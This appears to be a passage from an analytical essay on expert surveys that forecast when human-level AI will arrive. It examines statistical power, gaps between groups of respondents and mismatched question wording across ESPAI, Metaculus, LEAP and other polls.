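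The correction is arguably too strict for these two results. It suits a search through many variables, but the 2016 survey had already found both effects, in the same directions. A researcher checking only whether the regional gap reappeared in 2019 would be making a single test, so the p-value of 0.03 would be significant without a correction. The 2019 result modestly supports the gap, and the 2016 result, five standard errors from zero, is much stronger evidence.

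### How many people a comparison needs

Most other group differences that researchers tested for in these surveys were not statistically significant. Such results are weaker evidence that the groups agree when the groups are small or when people within them disagree widely.

The 2023 percentiles from AI Impacts for a 50% chance of HLMI, 7 years (15th) and 50 years (85th), give a measure of that disagreement. Suppose the logarithms of the answers follow a normal distribution. The 15th and 85th percentiles of a normal distribution are each 1.036 standard deviations from the middle, so the standard deviation of the logs is

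σ = ln(50/7) / (2 · 1.036) ≈ 0.95

The assumption is reasonable here because it predicts a median of about 19 years, and the actual median was 20. For FAOL, with percentiles of 20 and 200 years, the same calculation gives 1.11.

An analyst who wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level needs

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

people in each group, where δ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' waiting times. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

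| One group's wait, compared with the other's | People needed per group, HLMI | People needed per group, FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as long | About 430 | About 580 |
| 1.5 times as long | 86 | 118 |
| Twice as long | 30 | 40 |
| Three times as long | 12 | 16 |

Thirty people per group are enough to detect a doubling, but detecting a 20% gap takes about 14 times as many. These figures assume that everyone answered in the same format. Mixing the two formats without adjusting for the difference would require about 13% more people for HLMI.

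The 2023 survey is easily large enough to compare HLMI timelines by region of education. It has 624 respondents educated in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. A gap of less than 20% between the Asian-educated and North American-educated groups would probably show up.

Given this spread, where researchers studied is only a weak guide to their forecasts. If researchers educated outside Asia forecast waits 1.6 times as long on average, a randomly chosen Asian-educated researcher gives an earlier date than a randomly chosen one educated elsewhere about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Region accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the logarithms of the answers.

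Researchers seem to underestimate how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far their view of HLMI's timing differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% answered "a lot", and 44% answered "not much", although forecasts of the time until HLMI were commonly several times longer or shorter than the median.

### Seniority, citations, venue and employer

#### Seniority and citations

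Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or citation count on HLMI forecasts in 2023. These tests used far fewer people than the regional one. Each quarter of respondents had 36 to 65 people when grouped by time in the field, and 53 to 63 when grouped by citation count. The citation groups are probably so small because the team looked up public details for a random sample of only 369 respondents, and not all of them had received the HLMI question.

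A comparison of the quarter of respondents with the least time in the field (65 people) and the quarter with the most (59) has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one group's predicted wait is at least 1.6 times the other's, which is about the size of the regional gap. It would miss a true ratio of 1.3 about two times in three. A test for a steady trend across all four quarters would be somewhat more likely to detect a gap, but the 2023 result on its own cannot rule out a moderate seniority gap.

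The earlier surveys make the null result more convincing. In 2016, researchers with more seniority gave slightly later dates, and those with more citations gave slightly earlier ones. In the full 2019 regression, both signs were reversed. All four estimates were within one standard error of zero. A real gap large enough to matter would probably have had the same sign in both years, unless the difference between the two events affected it.

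AI Impacts also published 2023 results for nine levels of seniority, but these are about the chance that HLMI has an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, so they cannot be used to compare predicted dates.

#### Venue

The comparison between publication venues included many more people. Grace and colleagues compared 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had not. The two groups' 50% dates for HLMI differed by a quarter of a year. With roughly 1,000 people in one group and 700 in the other, a gap of about 14% would probably have been detectable, but the actual gap was 1%.

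The difference for FAOL was 6.3 years, which is only 7% of a 93-year wait and within the range that chance would normally produce. Among the narrower tasks, the largest differences were for beating professional testers at all Atari games (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years). Differences for the other tasks and occupations were all below 0.6 years. The published figures have plus and minus signs, but Grace and colleagues do not explain which group gave the later forecasts in each case, so only the sizes are usable.

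The paper's discussion describes the same results as a comparison between the NeurIPS and ICML subset and the full sample. That would be a weaker test, because the subset makes up 58% of the full sample and would be partly compared with itself. If this description is correct, the difference between the subset and the remaining respondents would be about 2.4 times the published one, or 15 years for FAOL and 0.6 years for HLMI, which would still be negligible.

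The 2019 regression doesn't help show whether answers differed by publication venue. Its coefficients are 0.792 for publishing at NeurIPS and 0.447 for ICML, with standard errors above 1.2. Everyone in the sample had published at one of the two conferences, and only ten people had published at both, so the regression can separate the two coefficients from its baseline only by comparing those ten with everyone else.

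#### Academia and industry

The only published estimate of a gap between academia and industry in these surveys comes from 2019. Academics predicted waits 1.2 times as long as other respondents did, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.7. That interval includes both no gap and a gap as large as the regional one.

In their 2023 results, Grace and colleagues compare academia and industry on the impact of HLMI and on the risk of extinction, where the medians were similar, but they give no HLMI dates by sector. They looked up respondents' characteristics, including sector, and report that most had no statistically significant association with beliefs about when HLMI would arrive or how it would turn out. If industry made up about a fifth of the sample they examined, as it did among respondents in 2016, they would probably have detected a gap between the sectors only if it was 1.5 times or more.

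People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so a gap between sectors could distort the survey's headline date. If industry researchers were 20% of respondents, they would be about 33% of non-respondents, and the survey would underweight them by about 11 percentage points relative to everyone invited. With the 2019 estimate of the gap, correcting for this would move the HLMI date about half a year earlier. At the upper end of the estimate's interval, the correction would be less than a year and a half.

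These results don't establish what researchers at the leading AI companies think. The surveys count anyone with a private employer who publishes at the chosen venues as "industry", and researchers at the leading companies are a small and unusual part of that group.

#### Gender

Women gave waits 22% shorter than men's in the 2016 regression and 31% shorter in the full 2019 regression, where the category also includes people of other genders. Neither result was significant, but only about 5% of respondents in 2016 and 9% in 2019 were women, so both estimates are very uncertain. Combining them gives waits about 28% shorter, at 1.4 standard errors from zero. The surveys included too few women to establish a gap of that size, but it would not be much smaller than the regional one, so it is worth testing in a larger sample.

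### Group gaps for occupations

Nearly all of these results concern HLMI or the similar event asked about in 2019. A gap that appeared for tasks but not for occupations could come from how the groups read the word "task". Two comparisons used FAOL, the one between venues and an older one between regions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the 2016 regional figures as years until a 50% chance of the event.

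| Event | Asia | Europe | North America | North America ÷ Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | Not given | 74 | 2.5 |
| FAOL | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 1.6 |
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 1.1 |

The Asian-educated group gave earlier dates than the North American-educated group in every row, which suggests that the gap does not depend on the word "task". But the two groups differed by less than five months on the question about truck drivers. On the question about AI researchers, the European-educated group gave the earliest date, 29 years before the Asian-educated group. The same people answered the five questions on FAOL and particular occupations, so those rows are not independent evidence.

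Only 97 respondents received the FAOL question in 2016. If their regional mix matched that of all respondents, about 30 had studied in Asia and 25 in North America. If their answers varied as much as the FAOL answers in 2023, the logarithm of the ratio would have a standard error of about 0.30 for groups of this size. The measured value is 0.48, or 1.6 standard errors from zero, so the FAOL gap would not be significant by itself.

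These data also cannot show whether the gap is smaller for FAOL than for HLMI. The ratio is smaller for FAOL (1.6 against 2.5), but that difference could be due to chance, and the gap in years is larger (64 against 44). In the 2023 edition, 774 people answered the FAOL question, about eight times as many as in 2016, but Grace and colleagues compare regional dates only for HLMI.

### Testing whether a gap survives a change of question

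This question could be answered much better with the 2023 data, because each of the four combinations of event and answer format was shown to some respondents in every region. A gap that reflects a general difference in beliefs about AI should appear in all four.

The analyst would first find the number of years until each respondent's 50% chance, then take its logarithm. Respondents give this number of years directly in the fixed-probabilities format, while in the fixed-years format the analyst would get it from the fitted curve. Answers of "never" need a cap, such as 1,000 years, because a few of them could dominate a group's average even on a log scale.

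Within each combination, the analyst then subtracts the average log wait of the Asian-educated group from that of everyone else. This gives four gaps, d₁ to d₄, with standard errors s₁ to s₄. Their average, giving more weight to the more precise ones, is

D = Σ (dᵢ / sᵢ²) / Σ (1 / sᵢ²)

and the test statistic adds up how far each gap is from that average, measured in standard errors:

Q = Σ (dᵢ − D)² / sᵢ²

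If the true gap is the same in all four combinations, Q will exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. The next table shows an example with invented gaps. The standard errors are roughly what the 2023 sample sizes would give if the fixed-years answers are as spread out as the others.

| Event | Format | Standard error | Invented gap (log) | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Fixed probabilities | 0.07 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
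| HLMI | Fixed years | 0.07 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| FAOL | Fixed probabilities | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| FAOL | Fixed years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

Here D is 0.42 and Q is 8.6, so the analyst would reject the hypothesis that the gap is the same in every row. Almost all of Q comes from the last row. Testing each row separately would have found the first three gaps significant and the fourth not. That would not have been enough to show that the gaps differ, because a gap of the same size can miss significance in a row with fewer people.

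If the gap between the groups changes with the answer format, at least part of it comes from how they report their forecasts, since the boxes people fill in can't change what they believe about HLMI. If the gap changes with the event being forecast, the groups may really disagree more about tasks than about occupations, so only the format comparison cleanly tests the effect of the questionnaire.

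A Q below 7.8 would not prove that the gap is constant either. With the 2023 sample, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the FAOL and HLMI ratios if they differ by a factor of about 1.3. If the HLMI ratio is 1.6, the test would usually detect a difference if the FAOL ratio were below 1.2, but not if it were 1.4. The analyst should therefore publish the four gaps and their intervals along with the test result.

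The calculation is weakest for the fixed-years answers on FAOL. The median chance at the last date offered was only 10%, so most of the 50% dates depend on the shape of the fitted curve. A second version of the test uses no curves. In each combination, the analyst pairs every Asian-educated respondent with every other respondent and counts how often the Asian-educated one gives the more optimistic answer, with ties counting as half. "More optimistic" means fewer years until a 50% chance in the fixed-probabilities format, and a higher probability within 20 years in the fixed-years format. Answers of "never" and 0% need no special treatment. With a gap of 1.6 times, the count would be about 64% of pairs for HLMI and slightly less for FAOL, where opinions are more spread out.

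Adamczewski's code for fitting and combining the curves is open source, but the test also needs each respondent's region. If AI Impacts removed that column from the published answers to protect respondents' identities, only its own analysts can run the test.

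## Differences between AI researchers and other communities

Most comparisons between AI researchers and other people rely on separately designed surveys, so their questions are rarely matched.

### A checklist for separate surveys

Matched questions have five features in common. For each feature, the table gives a case in which changing it moved the 50% year by more than a decade. The last row comes from a poll of 170 experts reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), and the other rows come from ESPAI.

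| Feature | What to check | Example | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | All tasks, most tasks or all jobs? Is physical work included? | HLMI 2042, FAOL 2098 (December 2024) | 56 years |
| Conditions | Does the question assume anything, such as arrival before a given year? | FAOL 2110, or about 2056 if it arrives before 2100 (2023) | About 54 years |
| Answer format | Did people enter years, enter probabilities or tick a box? | HLMI 2040 or 2057 (2023) | 17 years |
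| Survey date | How far apart were the surveys, and what happened in between? | HLMI 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 | 13 years |
| Aggregation | Mean or median? Of dates or of probabilities? | 2050 or 2072 from the same 29 people | 22 years |

The second row needs some explanation. Some surveys ask for a date on the assumption that the event happens this century. If G(t) is the chance of the event by year t, the 50% year under that assumption is the year when

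G(t) = G(2100) / 2

In Adamczewski's recalculation of the 2023 answers, the FAOL forecast reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110. A straight line between those points gives about 45% by 2100. Assuming that FAOL arrives by 2100 moves its median from 2110 to about 2056, when the forecast reaches half of that 45%. The same assumption moves the HLMI median only from 2047 to about 2040, because respondents were much less doubtful that HLMI would arrive by 2100. The gap between the two medians shrinks from 63 years to about 16. If a pollster asked economists the FAOL question with this assumption and compared the result with ESPAI's published date, economists who agreed exactly with AI researchers would seem to expect full automation half a century sooner.

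Some polls use neither of ESPAI's two answer formats. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) describes a poll in which Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when "we will achieve Superintelligence". They could choose the next 10 years, 10 to 25 years, more than 25 years, or never. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. The question did not specify a probability, so a Fellow who saw a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 60 could honestly have chosen either 10 to 25 years or more than 25 years. Readers cannot work out from such answers when respondents saw a 50% chance without guessing how sure they wanted to be before choosing an option.

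Using the mean instead of the median can even reverse which of two groups gives the later date. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most-cited AI authors gave a later median date than people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (2050 against 2040), but a slightly earlier mean date (2072 against 2073). Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers were enough to pull a group's mean decades past its median.

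### Metaculus and ESPAI

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events. On 26 July 2026, its forecast for the first "general AI system" was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The December 2024 edition of ESPAI gave 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. Metaculus forecasters therefore appear to expect human-level AI either 10 or 66 years sooner than AI researchers do, depending on which ESPAI date a writer picks. The surveys differ on every item of the checklist.

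| Feature | ESPAI, December 2024 | Metaculus, July 2026 | Probable effect on the 10-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | A set of tests, including robotics | Makes it too wide |
| Conditions | Science continues undisrupted; feasibility is enough | No such assumption; developers must announce the system | Makes it too narrow |
| Answer format | Half enter years, half enter probabilities | Forecasters shape a curve over dates | Unclear |
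| Survey date | December 2024 | July 2026 | Depends on which date one adjusts |
| Aggregation | Mean of the curves | Median, with more weight on recent forecasts | Makes it slightly too narrow |

The event being forecast matters most. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, criticizes the Metaculus definition as too strict because it includes a robotics test. Robotics lags behind other areas of AI, so AI could do remote jobs before it passes that test. The review also criticizes the definition as too lenient because it does not require a system to pursue long projects or have new scientific insights, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A machine that could do every task better than people, as HLMI requires, would presumably pass all of the Metaculus tests. A consistent forecaster should therefore give Metaculus's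 event an earlier date than HLMI, and an earlier Metaculus date is not by itself evidence of disagreement.

Metaculus's own forecasts show how much the definition can matter. The date for an easier event, "weakly general AI", was August 2028, about four years before the date for the harder event. Counted from July 2026, the waits are 2.1 and 6.2 years, so the second is about three times as long as the first. The 18-year wait for HLMI in ESPAI is, in turn, about three times as long as the 6.2-year wait. A difference in difficulty like the one between Metaculus's two events would be enough to produce the whole gap between the 6.2-year and 18-year waits.

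The answer format could widen or narrow the gap. In the two ESPAI formats, the rough estimates of the wait for HLMI from 2024 are 13 and 26 years, which correspond to 2037 and 2050. The Metaculus format matches neither, so the gap could be anywhere from 5 to 18 years.

The best way to correct for the different survey dates would be to use Metaculus's forecast from December 2024. As a rough substitute, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts forecasts for Metaculus's definitions at about five years away as of 2025, or around 2030, which would widen the gap with HLMI to about 12 years. One could instead update the researchers' HLMI date. It moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two editions, and another 19 months at that pace would take it to about 2035, only three years after the Metaculus date of about 2032. This assumes the trend continued,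 which nobody can check until AI Impacts publishes newer answers.

Metaculus forecasters are also self-selected, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI. They may well expect faster progress than the average conference author, but the 10-year gap between these two sources is poor evidence of that. The 66-year gap is even weaker evidence, since most of it is the difference between forecasts for HLMI and FAOL.

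### Two older polls of several groups

A team that asks several groups the same question at about the same time avoids all five mismatches. Müller and Bostrom did this in 2012 and 2013, and Walsh reused their definition in early 2017. Both polls predate today's AI systems, so the dates respondents forecast are mainly of historical interest, but the differences between groups are still informative.

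Their event requires a machine to match a typical person in most professions, and AI Impacts adapted HLMI from it. Respondents in both polls estimated the years by which the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The table gives the years for 50%.

| Poll | Group | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 2048 | 2092 |
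| 2012–13 | Artificial general intelligence conferences | 72 | 2040 | 2073 |
| 2012–13 | Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2050 | 2097 |
| 2012–13 | 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 2072 |
| 2017 | Authors at two AI conferences | 200 | 2061 | Not given |
| 2017 | Robotics researchers | 101 | 2065 | Not given |
| 2017 | Readers of a news article | 548 | 2039 | Not given |

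#### Experts in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom's response rates were 65% for the artificial general intelligence (AGI) conferences, 49% for the philosophy conference, 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. They had organized or hosted the AGI and philosophy conferences, so the people surveyed from those groups knew who was asking. The AGI group gave the earliest dates and made up 42% of all respondents, and its median of 2040 is the same as the overall median. Without that group, the overall median would probably have been close to 2050.

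This group predicted a wait of 27 years from 2013 and the most-cited authors predicted 37, but the difference could still be due to chance. Only 29 of the most-cited authors replied, so if answers varied as much as in ESPAI's 2023 data, the gap is about 1.5 standard errors.

The averages also leave out everyone who ticked "never". Seven people (4%) did so for the 50% date and 28 (about one in six) for the 90% date. A comparison of groups at 90% would therefore include only people who were fairly confident that the event would happen.

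#### Experts and newspaper readers in 2017

Walsh suspected that these enthusiasts had made the earlier poll's dates too early. He surveyed authors at two general AI conferences, robotics researchers, and readers of The Conversation, a news site that publishes academics. The median date for an even chance was 2061 among the AI authors, 2065 among the robotics researchers, and 2039 among the readers. Counted from 2017, the AI authors' median was 44 years away and the readers' was 22.

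A twofold difference between groups of 200 and 548 is far too large to be due to chance, and it is consistent with their other answers. All three groups first judged which of 70 occupations were likely to be at risk of automation within two decades. The readers chose 36.5 on average, the AI authors 31.1 and the robotics researchers 29.0. People who chose more occupations tended to give earlier dates.

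But the readers had found the survey through an article about an AI program that had just beaten top poker players. The article also discussed a study of jobs at risk of automation before inviting them to take part. The AI authors presumably answered the same questions without that introduction. The article may have led readers to predict earlier dates, and those who clicked through may have been more impressed by AI than those who did not. The poll cannot show how much of the gap each of these effects explains.

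The four-year gap between AI authors and robotics researchers is not evidence of a real difference. Respondents chose a year from a list that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolation. If 30% of respondents chose 2075, a shift of five percentage points would move the median by four years, and chance could easily produce such a shift in groups of this size. Walsh's 90% dates for these two groups, 2109 and 2118, are even less reliable. Both fall after 2100, the last year on the list, so the exact dates depend on the year he assigned to the answer "after 2100".

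Asking about different events can hide a disagreement as well as create an apparent one. In surveys less than a year apart, Walsh's AI authors dated their event to 2061, and the 2016 edition of ESPAI gave the same year for HLMI. Walsh's event is easier to reach than HLMI, so respondents with the same beliefs should have dated it earlier. Either the two samples disagreed, or features of Walsh's survey, such as its 70 questions about occupations, pushed its dates later.

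### Experts, superforecasters and the public in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys the same people about AI. When the panel began in June 2025, it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public.

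The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

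| Median answer | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | Not given |
| 50% year for that agreement, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |
| 50% year for AI completing 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

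The three-year gap for AGI is too small to show that superforecasters and experts disagree. Counted from 2026, the experts expect AGI in 24 years and the superforecasters in 21, a ratio of 1.14. If the spread of answers was similar to ESPAI's, that ratio would be only about one standard error above 1, even if all 60 superforecasters and all the experts had answered.

In 2022, superforecasters expected AGI later than experts did. The tournament behind *Forecasting Existential Risks* asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he would do so by 2050, and experts gave 45.5%. This gap is also uncertain because no more than 15 experts answered, and the question differed from the one in the other survey. Still, neither group gave the later forecast in both surveys.

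The public's position relative to the experts also differs between surveys. In Walsh's poll the non-experts gave much earlier dates than the experts, whereas on the 2026 software question the public's date was seven years later than the experts'. The two surveys asked about different events and sampled different groups. Walsh's non-experts had clicked through from an article about AI, and 85% of them had a degree. The institute recruited its public sample separately and weighted it to resemble the US population. Two samples labeled "the public" can differ more from each other than either does from the experts.

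#### Comparing the panel with ESPAI

The experts' 2050 is not a 50% year in ESPAI's sense, because it assumes that the panel will accept AGI before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. If it happens, the median forecasts put the 25%, 50% and 75% points at 2039, 2050 and 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 20%, 40% and 60% for those years, so the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. (This treats the medians of separate answers as one person's forecast, which is only approximately right.)

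The panel's date of 2057 is 15 years later than ESPAI's 2042 for HLMI, even though the panel's event leaves out physical work and a tenth of the tasks in each job, and so should come sooner. The panel also answered later, when researchers' forecasts had been moving earlier, and it was asked for a year, which tends to produce early dates. All three differences should have made the panel's date earlier than ESPAI's, so the panel's experts may be more cautious than ESPAI's respondents.

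However, other features of the question could have made their date later. AGI must be on sale, and more than half of the panelists must agree that it exists. Reaching that agreement might take years if the criteria are hard to check. The institute's article also uses a different standard from the 90th percentile in a footnote, which refers to a system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone comparing the result with another survey should use the wording that respondents saw.

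Even within this one survey, the date of an answer may have mattered. Three days before the survey closed, METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model completed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Someone who answered in the last three days could have seen a result close to what the median expert predicted for the end of the year. If one group tended to answer late, it would have had better information than the others.

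### When respondents misread the same question

Different groups may interpret the same question differently. In its first wave in 2025, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It then asked respondents what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

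In the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard first objected that even the slow scenario, in which AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, assumed a lot of progress and might influence the answers. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the opposite, that the slow scenario had already been achieved. On 20 November 2025, Bouchard added that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

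The report's author defended the format as a way to score and reward forecasts about something as vague as "rapid progress", because the institute can check them against a panel's verdict in 2030. But the institute accepted the criticism of its wording, and by 2 December the report said that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The difference can be large. Let q be a respondent's probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b the share they expect to choose it if it does not. The share they should expect on average is

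S = q · a + (1 − q) · b

A respondent might give rapid progress a 10% chance and expect 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. That respondent should answer 21.5%. If they misread the question and give their own probability, they answer 10%. If they give the share they expect in the most likely outcome, they answer 15%. The corrected report describes the question accurately, but readers can't tell from it which of these quantities each respondent gave. At least one respondent said afterwards that they had misread the question.

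For a comparison between groups, the damage depends on who misreads the question. Suppose everyone holds the beliefs in this example, and a share m₁ of one group and m₂ of another give their own probability instead of S. The gap between the groups' average answers is then

(m₁ − m₂) · (q − S)

If 80% of the public and 20% of the experts misread the question, the public's average answer would be 12.3% and the experts' 19.2%. The public would seem more skeptical about AI, even though the two groups agree completely and read the same question. In a sample of 1,400 people, the difference would probably be statistically significant.

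If both groups misread the question equally often, the misreading creates no false gap but can hide a real one. In the example, two groups whose probabilities differ by 20 points should give expected shares only 13 points apart, because each group allows for panelists who will choose the wrong scenario. Survey designers therefore need to match the wording and also test whether the groups understand the question in the same way.

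The 2026 question about AGI still relies on the panel's verdict, but it asks for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree. This is much closer to the respondent's own belief, because someone who trusts the majority to judge correctly should give the same probability for AGI as for the vote.

### Economists and AI experts

Economists are reputed to be more skeptical about AI than the people who build it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this with matched questions. Economists and AI experts were surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026, using slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. The final sample had 69 economists and 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy). The AI experts are therefore not the academic authors who dominate ESPAI, and the question is about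 progress by a fixed date, not the arrival of human-level AI.

Economists and AI experts gave almost the same answers. In both groups, the middle half of the probabilities for slow progress ranged from about 17% to 60%. For rapid progress, the range was 7% to 20% among economists and 5% to 20% among AI experts. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% probability and moderate progress 47%. Only about 3% of the experts invited finished the survey, which took eight hours on average, so economists with little interest in AI may be missing.

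Economists and AI experts did differ about what AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues asked them to assume the rapid scenario and forecast US economic growth in the late 2040s. The median forecast was 3.5% a year among economists and 5.3% among AI experts. If respondents have adoption in mind when they answer the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the two groups could therefore answer it differently even if they agreed about what machines will be able to do.

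LEAP's early waves also suggest that forecasts differ little between professions. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts in pairs on every question where one answer clearly implied more AI progress than another. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 20 expected by chance. With 68 to 119 people in each profession, these comparisons could miss moderate differences, but they would probably have detected a gap of decades between economists and computer scientists.
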